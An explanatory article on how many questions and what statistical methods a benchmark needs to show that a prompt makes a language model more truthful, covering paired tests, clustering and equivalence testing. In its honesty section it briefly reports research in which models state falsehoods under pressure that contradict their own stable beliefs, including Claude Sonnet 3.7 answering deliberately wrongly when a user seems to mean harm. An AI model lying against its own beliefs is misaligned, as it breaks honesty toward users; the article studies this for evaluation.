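# How large and how carefully built a benchmark must be to show that a prompt makes a language model more truthful

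## What a test of a truthfulness prompt measures

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People steer it with a prompt, the text before or around a question, including any standing instructions in a system prompt. Models often state falsehoods fluently, and changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try. The new prompt might ask for honesty, tell the model to answer as an expert, or invite it to say when it does not know. To find out whether a change helps, researchers run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. These benchmarks often have a few dozen to a few hundred questions.

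Suppose a model takes a 100-question test in the middle of that range. It gets 60 questions right with a plain prompt, and 66 of the same 100 right when the prompt also tells it to give only true answers. Whether the added instruction made the model more truthful depends on what counted as "right" and on how easily the two scores could have come out differently.

### Truthful, informative, accurate, honest

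The usual definition of truthfulness comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I don't know" counts as truthful even when the model could have given the right answer, and so does a true remark that misses the point. A model that answers "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. Because nobody wants such a model, *TruthfulQA* also scores whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

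Studies of factual questions more often report accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and there "I don't know" earns nothing. The two scores can part company quickly. Suppose that every answer in the example is either correct, false or an "I don't know", and that "right" meant truthful. The rise from 60 to 66 could then have come about in any of these ways:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | False | Truthful | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions |
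|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second prompt: six errors corrected | 66 | 0 | 34 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Second prompt: six errors withheld | 60 | 6 | 34 | 66% | 60% | 64% |
| Second prompt: six errors and ten correct answers withheld | 50 | 16 | 34 | 66% | 50% | 60% |

The last row ties for best on truthfulness alone, but many users would call it a failure because the prompt removed ten correct answers along with six false ones.

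Real models differ in this way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about a range of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time. Gemma's answers were false 58.7% of the time and Llama's only 30.0%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. If refusals count as truthful, Gemma scores 41% and Llama 70%, despite their equal accuracy. Another model, GPT-oss-20B, declined 55.9% of the questions, which limits its usefulness.

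Switching to another single score does not solve the problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, separates correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Its results illustrate how a model can raise its plain accuracy by guessing and its accuracy on attempted questions by hedging. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, accordingly gives a separate figure for how often a model abstains when it fails to answer correctly. For a test of a prompt, the simplest course is to publish all three counts so that readers can calculate any of these scores.

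Honesty is a matter of what the model believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out three properties as implications:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone gives no such guarantee, because an honest system with a false belief will state the falsehood. Hence the division that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, draw between two kinds of untruthful answer: in one the model expresses a belief that happens to be wrong, and in the other it contradicts a belief that it holds. (A system with no beliefs that makes no statements passes all three tests, which is the "No comment" problem again.)

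Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so those who measure honesty rely on the consistency of a model's answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate a fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat a stable answer as the model's belief, and count what it said under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60), so a high score on plain factual questions is poor evidence of honesty.

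Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, separate lies from mistakes in a similar way. In one of their settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording is neutral and incorrectly when it implies that the user means harm, so ignorance cannot explain the wrong answers. They also argue that a general technique for encouraging honesty supplies no facts about the test questions, so if the model gives more true answers, it cannot have learned them from the technique. The same applies to the instruction in the running example, which contains no facts either. The six extra truthful answers may have been luck. If the instruction did produce them, it did so by changing how the model used knowledge it already had, or by making it abstain.

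### From 100 questions to all the others

Luck affects the result because the 100 questions are a sample from a much larger set of similar questions that someone might have asked instead. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen and infinite "super-population". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A claim that a prompt makes a model more truthful is nearly always about generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy carry more uncertainty, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without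 differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share right and n the number of questions. For the first prompt that is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The second prompt's 66 comes out at 4.7. So each score is uncertain by roughly as much as the whole gap between them. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through a near relative of this case, two models with 50 and 52 right out of 100. The number right has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is ordinary, and this holds even if each model would give the same answer to the same question every time.

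A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The first prompt's interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the second's from 57% to 75%. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. If researchers kept computing such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests alone, though many still overstate how certain an interval is.

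The P value is how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two prompts were equally good. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its P value is 0.05 or less. If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 questions, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of 6.8 points and a P value of about 0.38, so it would not be significant.

It does not follow that the second prompt is useless. Greenland and colleagues list that inference among the standard misreadings, and the interval for the gap shows why: it runs from about −7 to +19 points, which leaves room for a harmful prompt and for an excellent one. They also stress that a P value rests on every assumption behind it, including that nobody chose which result to present after looking at the results. (The model actually answered the same questions twice. A paired comparison, which goes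 question by question, makes use of that and usually narrows the interval.)

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size, if that difference is real. If the second prompt is truly 6 points better, a test that gives each prompt a separate set of 100 questions would reach significance about one time in seven. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Here it is about 18 points. Few people expect that much improvement from adding a sentence to a prompt, so a nonsignificant result from such a test is weak evidence against the prompt.

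### Four things sampled

A test uses one set of questions, one set of answers, one wording and one model, and any of these could have been different.

A test's questions limit the subjects its result covers. A hundred questions about health myths support a claim about health myths, but extending that claim to law or history requires an argument beyond the statistics. Sometimes the fixed set of questions is all that matters. Sida Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where someone may care about exactly those questions. In that case, there is no uncertainty from drawing questions.

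A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question truthfully one time and falsely the next. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes 39 obscure factual questions, each put to the models four times. DeepSeek-V3-0324 averaged 75.0% correct, with a standard deviation between runs of 5.3 points, or about two questions. With one answer per question, a tester cannot tell whether a difference on a particular question comes from the new prompt or from chance. The standard error of 5 points in the running example already includes both this random variation and the variation between questions. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the random variation.

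People can ask a model for honesty in hundreds of ways, and a test of one wording supports a conclusion about that wording, not about asking for honesty in general. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats wordings, like questions, as a random sample. In his formula, the error contributed by wording shrinks only as the number of wordings grows. That error may be small. Four prompt variants on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. But a tester who has tried only one wording can't know whether the error is small in their own test.

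Models are the most awkward of the four, because researchers disagree on whether to treat them as a sample. Messing does not, arguing that people generally choose a model deliberately and have no wider population of models in mind. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that seven language models assign to the same texts, and one of its analyses treats the seven as draws from a broader population of possible models. Either choice can be right, depending on the claim. A company deciding whether to add a sentence to its product's system prompt needs to test only the model in that product. The running example also tests only one model, which is a sample of one for the broader claim that the sentence makes language models more truthful.

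### Random and systematic error

Random error can raise a score in one test and lower it in the next, so it averages out as the number of questions grows. It shrinks slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the first prompt's standard error from 4.9 points to 2.4, and 10,000 questions would bring it to 0.5.

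Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so adding questions does not reduce it. Suppose the instruction to give only true answers makes the model hedge. In every 100 answers, the grader (the person or model that decides whether an answer is truthful) then passes 4 hedged falsehoods that it would have caught in plain language. Four points of the 6-point gain therefore come from the grader's errors. With 10,000 questions, the same four points would still come from those errors, but the gain would be highly statistically significant. An answer key (the reference answers used for scoring) with a consistent slant causes the same problem.

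*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, expresses this as a formula. The formula splits a score into parts due to the system under test, the question, the grader and their combinations. One of those parts is a particular grader's bias towards a particular system, which only adding graders can reduce, however many questions the benchmark has. In a prompt test, the model under each prompt counts as a separate system.

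Grader bias can be large. Messing broke down the uncertainty in a 141-item safety benchmark graded by three language models, and found that differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of it and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Averaging over several graders removes much of the bias specific to each one, but not the mistakes they share. Finding those requires an outside check, such as labels from people who know the answers.

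A larger benchmark can make the reported confidence interval more misleading. In Messing's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the choice of grader and wording contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around a score that the grader and wording had shifted.

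## Theory: how many questions a comparison of two prompts needs

A larger benchmark reduces random error but does not correct a biased grader. A short calculation gives the size a test needs. It assumes at first that the model answers each question once under each prompt, that each answer is scored right or wrong, and that the questions are drawn independently from the wider set of similar questions.

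### The paired sample-size formula

The model answers the same questions under both prompts, so each question has a difference score: +1 if the model is right only under the second prompt, −1 if only under the first, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the measured gain, which is 0.06, or 6 points, in the running example.

Questions with a score of +1 or −1 are discordant. Let d be the share of discordant questions and δ the true gain, both over an unlimited supply of questions. The sample size then follows in four steps:

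1. The average difference score is δ.
2. The square of a difference score is 1 for a discordant question and 0 for any other, so the average square is d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which here is d − δ².
3. Averaging over n questions divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the measured gain is √((d − δ²)/n).
4. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gains scatter around the true gain, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true gain must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

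Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²) / δ².

| True gain δ | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

The number of questions needed quadruples when the gain is halved and halves when d is halved. A set of 200 questions can usually detect a 10-point gain, will often miss a 5-point gain, and will almost never detect a 1-point gain. The 70 in the bottom row is a best case, in which every discordant question favours the second prompt. Raising the power from 80% to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which adds about a third to every number in the table.

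*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports much the same result from simulations. In one comparison, only the new model is right on 6% of questions and only the old model on 4%, so d is 10% and the true gain is 2 points. Power was about 25% with 500 questions and nearly 80% with 2,000. With 500 questions, the gains that reached significance were on average almost double the true gain.

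For the running example, the formula needs a value of d, which can't be calculated from the two totals. If the model got 60 and then 66 of the same 100 questions right, the number of discordant questions could be anything from 6 to 74. Detecting a true 6-point gain takes about 210 questions at d = 10%, 430 at d = 20% and 650 at d = 30%. With the test's 100 questions and d = 20%, the power is about 27% and the smallest detectable difference is 12 points.

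The difficulty of the questions is a poor guide to d. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Compressing a model is a fair stand-in for slightly altering its prompt, though the figures shouldn't be expected to carry over exactly. The median d was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. The median was 14.0% on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, but 4.8% on GPQA, which is harder, so a comparison on GPQA needed only about a third as many questions as one on MMLU.

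A pilot run with both prompts is a better guide, although small pilots are imprecise. If 20 of 100 pilot questions are discordant, the true d could easily be 12% or 28%, so a careful tester would plan for a figure towards the upper end.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest difference that an existing benchmark can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test questions, uses a stricter 1% significance level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.58. Its five best systems disagree on only 3.6% of questions on average, but the smallest detectable difference among them is 3.6 points, and the largest gap between any two is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 questions, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to be 34 points apart for the difference to be detectable. The benchmark therefore publishes no rankings by language.

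### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong scores is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant questions. A question that the model gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, is no evidence for either. If the prompts are equally good, each discordant question is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. Let b be the number of questions right only under the second prompt, and c the number right only under the first. The test statistic is

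(b − c)² / (b + c),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96.

Each row below is consistent with 60 right under the first prompt and 66 under the second:

| Right only under the second prompt | Right only under the first prompt | Statistic | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 7 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

The 6-point gain is significant only if there are no more than eight discordant questions. That is possible, but the new instruction would have left at least 92 of the 100 results unchanged. In the middle row, where d is 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +15 points. Readers cannot tell which row applies from the two percentages alone, so the write-up should include the counts b and c.

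The version of McNemar's test above relies on a normal approximation. The "exact conditional" version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives a p-value of 0.26 for the middle row instead of 0.18. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version has considerably less power than the approximate one. A compromise called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.19 for the middle row and needs at most about three more questions than the approximate version to reach the same power.

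The choice between the exact and approximate versions of the test can also matter on large sets when a result is borderline. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions. The P value was 0.049 with the approximate version and 0.054 with the exact one. Testers should pick a version before they see the results. On small sets, the normal approximation behind the sample-size formula can also fail.

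### What pairing saves

Suppose instead that the tester gives each prompt its own set of questions. The variances of the two scores then add up, and the number of questions for each prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.06² ≈ 1,010.

For an unpaired test, someone would have to write about 2,020 questions in all. The paired test at d = 20% needs only 430, each answered under both prompts, for a total of 860 answers.

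Pairing helps because the model tends to answer the same questions correctly under both prompts. A hard question lowers both scores, so its effect cancels in the difference. If the results under the two prompts were unrelated, d would be about 47% in this example and pairing would not reduce the number of answers needed. In general, if the two sets of scores vary by similar amounts and have correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the gain by 1 − r.

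Kotawala measured the effect of pairing in 40 real comparisons between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed per model by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. One model's answers under two similar prompts will probably agree more often than the answers of two different models, which would make the reduction larger. (The article attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.)

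Kotawala also checked that the paired formula gives the intended power of 80%. For three of the comparisons, with gaps of 6 to 10 points, he drew random sets of the recommended size from the real results. McNemar's test reached significance in 80% to 83% of 1,000 draws.

The variance of the difference between two prompts' scores includes a contribution from each prompt. It is easy to start from the variance of a single score by mistake, which gives about half the number of questions needed. In Kotawala's worked example, with accuracies of 60% and 65% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028 questions, but the mistaken calculation gives 515.

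### Repeated answers

The formula in terms of d lumps together the effect of the new prompt and the randomness of the model's answers. Miller separates them in a more general formula, which also covers scores other than right and wrong:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

The gain would be larger on some questions than on others even if the model answered each question so many times that its average score under each prompt was exact, and ω² is the variance of those gains. The terms σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances from the randomness of a single answer under prompts A and B, averaged over the questions. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With right-or-wrong scores and one answer each, the sum in brackets is the same d − δ² as before.

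Randomness in a model's answers can account for much of d. In one of Miller's illustrations, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes each σ² equal to 1/6. Running the same prompt twice on such a set would produce discordant results on a third of the questions. How random real models are has to be measured.

Miller's first example leaves out this randomness. With ω² set to 1/9, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Miller mistakenly derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. His own formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The figure of 969 would be correct for a correlation of one third. Since both figures rest on invented inputs, the 1,000-question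 minimum should carry less weight than a calculation with a measured d.

His second example has only 198 questions, keeps ω² at 1/9 and sets σ² to 1/6 for each model. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question, about 10.5 with two, 8.8 with four and 7.5 with ten, so most of the improvement comes from the first few extra answers. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 6.6, because more answers don't reduce ω².

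Adding new questions helps more than repeating old ones. Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. If those answers came from 1,980 different questions, the smallest detectable difference in this example would be about 4.2 points instead of 7.5. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce or expensive, as they often are for truthfulness, because somebody has to research each correct answer.

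Some testers try to avoid the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how freely the model departs from its most probable wording. Miller advises against it. For example, a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions might be spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. The total variance is the same as with a single random answer to each question, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the model's chances are instead spread evenly from one third to 100%, its average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

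For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score. This removes the randomness of the answer. The method doesn't work for free-form answers, where many falsehoods appear.

### Clustered questions

A tester who treats ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent results will get a standard error that is far too small. The same problem arises whenever questions come in clusters, such as several about the same passage, topic or popular myth. Questions by the same writer may also form a cluster. If the model knows the topic, it will tend to get most of the cluster right, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

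Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The tester multiplies each question's deviation from the average score by the deviation of every other question in the same cluster, adds up the products, and divides the sum by n². Adding the result to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of the clustered one. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes. If they tend to be similar, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

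He calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. A cluster is a group of questions about the same passage in the first two benchmarks, and a group of translations of the same school mathematics problem in the third. The effective sample size in the last column is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. It follows from the other columns because sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error.

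| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the effective sample size. Its standard error tripled when Miller accounted for the clusters.

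For planning, a simpler formula is enough. If all clusters contain m questions, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The number of questions has to be multiplied by this factor, and dividing the actual number by it gives the effective sample size. In the running example, the test needs about 600 questions instead of 430 independent ones if they come in groups of five with ρ = 0.1. Adding clusters is better than enlarging them. With 20 topics and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, however many questions the tester writes on each topic.

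In a comparison of prompts, ρ should describe the difference scores, not the scores themselves. If a topic is hard under both prompts, that difficulty cancels out, so ρ reflects only how much a prompt's benefit varies by topic, which may be a little or a lot. Kotawala estimated ρ for neighbouring models near the top of a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and found a median of 0.001. Even that nearly doubled the required number of questions, because each subject has about 859.

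For one pair, most of the gap came from particular subjects and ρ was 0.036, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark contains. Fourteen subjects are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but the same problem applies to comparisons of prompts. An instruction that corrects medical myths and has no other effect could produce a convincing result on 500 questions, but that result would depend on how many of the questions happened to be medical.

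### Scores near 100%

Tests of better models need more questions, because fewer errors remain for a prompt to correct. In the running example, the second prompt removes 6 of 40 errors, or 15%, and a test at d = 20% needs about 430 questions. Suppose a stronger model gets 96% right with the first prompt, and the second again removes 15% of the errors, a gain of 0.6 points. If d falls in proportion to the errors, to 2%, the test needs about 4,300 questions.

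Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, list adequate statistical power as one of four criteria for a good benchmark, meaning that the benchmark should be large and difficult enough to detect any difference in performance that matters. They consider a few thousand questions enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but they estimate that detecting it takes about 100 times as much data.

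The formula gives a hundredfold increase when δ falls to a tenth and d stays the same, which is close to the worst case. Two systems that score 98% and 98.1% can disagree on at most 3.9% of questions, and only if they never get the same question wrong. In practice, strong systems share many of their errors. Card and colleagues fitted a formula for agreement to pairs of high-scoring models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Their formula gives a d of about 13% for the first of these comparisons and about 2% for the second. With those values, the number of questions needed grows between ten and twenty times, from roughly 10,000 to well over 100,000. Even this lower estimate is far more than anyone is likely to write and check by hand.

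The practical remedy is to use a moderate number of harder questions, but how the tester selects them matters. Bowman and Dahl object to building a benchmark out of questions that one particular model gets wrong, because this favours models that are merely different from it. Selecting questions this way can also bias a comparison of prompts. If a tester keeps only the questions that the model failed under the first prompt, any second prompt will appear to help. Even running the first prompt again would appear to help, because some of the failures were bad luck.

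### Showing that a prompt makes no useful difference

A nonsignificant result does not show that a prompt is useless, and no finite test can show that the true difference between two prompts is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that the difference is too small to matter, if the tester decided before the test how large a difference would matter.

The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, say 5 points either way. The most common procedure, explained in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, is then to run two one-sided significance tests, one of the hypothesis that the prompt helps by 5 points or more and one of the hypothesis that it hurts by 5 points or more. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the tester concludes that the prompts are equivalent within the margin. A quicker way to reach the same conclusion is to check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference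 lies entirely inside the margin.

Together with an ordinary significance test, this allows four outcomes: different, equivalent, both, or neither. In the running example with 20 discordant questions, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to +13 points. It includes zero and extends well past +5, so the outcome is "neither".

A large test can find a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent to no difference. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compares each model's results in the two languages on 900 matched puzzles. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all lay within the equivalence margin of 10 points. That margin would be far too wide for most tests of a prompt, because some very useful prompts would count as equivalent to no change.

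The sample size for an equivalence test, with a margin of Δ and a true difference of zero, is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² d / Δ².

The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 replaces the earlier 0.84 because both tests have to succeed, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% for each test. At d = 20%, margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 points require about 17,100, 4,300, 680 and 170 questions, roughly a tenth more than detecting differences of the same sizes.

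These figures are minimums. If the prompt does help a little, the true gain is closer to the margin, so the test needs more questions. With a true gain of 2 points and a margin of 5, it needs about 1,400 instead of 680.

Singh tabulates such sample sizes for eleven groups of benchmarks, but uses 0.84 where Lakens has 1.28. This makes the sample sizes about 28% too small and gives a power of 60% instead of the stated 80%. For example, for the median d of 12% and a margin of 2 points, the table lists 1,855 questions, but the correct number is about 2,570. The same error explains Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more questions than showing equivalence at the same margin.

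Singh's constants do suit a narrower question that many prompt testers will care about more. Someone deciding whether to adopt a prompt may only want to rule out a gain of 5 points or more, and may not care whether the prompt does harm. Lakens notes that a single one-sided test is enough for that. At d = 20%, this test needs about 500 questions.

No statistical rule determines the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. For a truthfulness prompt, that could be the smallest gain that would justify a longer system prompt or a few more refusals. If researchers have no such basis for choosing, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This makes the test's limits explicit, but it lets a tester with 50 questions set a margin so wide that a finding of equivalence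 means very little.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows how a margin fixed in advance limits the conclusions. It compares systems that turn written instructions into workflows, using 635 paired pass-or-fail checks and an equivalence margin of 5 points. One system built on a cheaper model was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. Its equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 held only at a margin of 7 points, so the paper claims only "near-parity" with that model.

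Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Equal scores are weak evidence by themselves. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right than the original did. In the older and larger of Singh's two collections, 69% of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points, as did 78% in the newer one.

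## Simulations and surveys: how small benchmarks behave

The sample-size formulas suit simple scores and fairly large tests. In other cases, researchers can estimate power by simulating thousands of test results and counting how many reach significance. Simulation can also show how misleading a significant result from a small test may be. Researchers can survey published work to find out how many tests were too small to reliably detect the gains claimed.

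### Estimating power by simulation

Card and colleagues describe the method in a general form. The researcher first chooses a number of questions, a significance test and a true effect, then writes a short program that produces results as they would come out if that effect were real. The program repeats three steps several thousand times:

1. Generate one complete set of results.
2. Calculate the measured effect and its P value.
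3. Check whether the effect is significant and in the right direction.

Power is the share of simulated tests that find a significant result. In the opening example, 65% of all people prefer the second of two dialogue systems, so the program simulates each person's choice by tossing a coin weighted 65% toward that system. More than 80% of the simulated tests find a significant preference with 100 people, but only about 30% do with 25.

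To simulate two prompts with right-or-wrong scores, the program needs only the share of discordant questions, d, and the true gain. If d is 20% and the true gain is 6 points, each simulated question has a 13% chance of being answered correctly only under the second prompt and a 7% chance of being answered correctly only under the first. McNemar's test on 100 such questions reaches significance about 27% of the time, which matches the result from the formula.

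Simulation is more useful where no simple formula exists. Card and colleagues apply it to BLEU, a translation score that researchers calculate for a whole set of sentences instead of averaging scores for individual sentences. They estimate that 2,000 sentences give about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. Someone testing a truthfulness prompt could simulate clusters of questions, repeated answers or graders who disagree.

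The hard part is choosing realistic assumptions. Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of values and, where possible, taking them from earlier results on similar questions. They checked this advice on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with one set of questions for development and another for the final test. Across 144 models, the gaps between models on one set correlated at 0.99 with the gaps on the other, and so did their rates of agreement. The development results implied at least 80% power for 19 submissions, and 14 of those (74%) improved significantly on the previous best model in the final test.

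They also warn against calculating a test's power from the gain it has just measured, which only restates the P value in another form, and against adding questions until the result becomes significant. The second practice is worse because it will eventually produce a significant result even if the two prompts are equally good.

### Test sets too small for the claimed gains

In May 2020 Card and colleagues estimated the smallest detectable difference for the accuracy tasks in GLUE, the collection of language-understanding tasks, and for SQuAD 2.0. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result, and with the next gain that a fitted trend predicted. The models are long out of date, but the sizes of the test sets are still instructive. These are eight of the nine sets:

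| Test set | Questions | Smallest detectable difference (points) | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
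| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

On the three smallest sets, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest detectable difference. The larger sets look adequate by that comparison, but the averages include some large early gains that later models were unlikely to repeat. Only QNLI was large enough to detect the predicted next gain. The trend used for these predictions is only a rough guide, since it predicts a loss on WNLI.

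Card and colleagues also examined 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers, most of which had reported no significance test on the test set. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, 51% would have been significant, and only 37% met both conditions. These figures rest on predicted rates of agreement between models, so they are more reliable for the literature as a whole than for any single paper.

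Tests with human raters were smaller still. Of 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 18% used more than 200. The most common design had 100 items and three raters. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, that design had adequate power only if the two systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

Even much larger benchmarks can leave close results unsettled. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) were not significant.

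Each of those gaps would have been significant if tested alone, with an unpaired P value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, but none was after the correction. Chandrahas had only total scores, so he could not run a paired test, which might have distinguished the models. He therefore calls three an upper bound. Comparing many prompts requires the same kind of correction.

### Exaggerated and reversed effects

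Besides missing real improvements, a small test with low power tends to overstate the ones it detects, because only an unusually large measured gain can reach significance. Some significant results even point in the wrong direction. Card and colleagues call the average factor by which significant results exaggerate the true effect Type M error, and the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign Type S error. The simulation that estimates power can estimate both.

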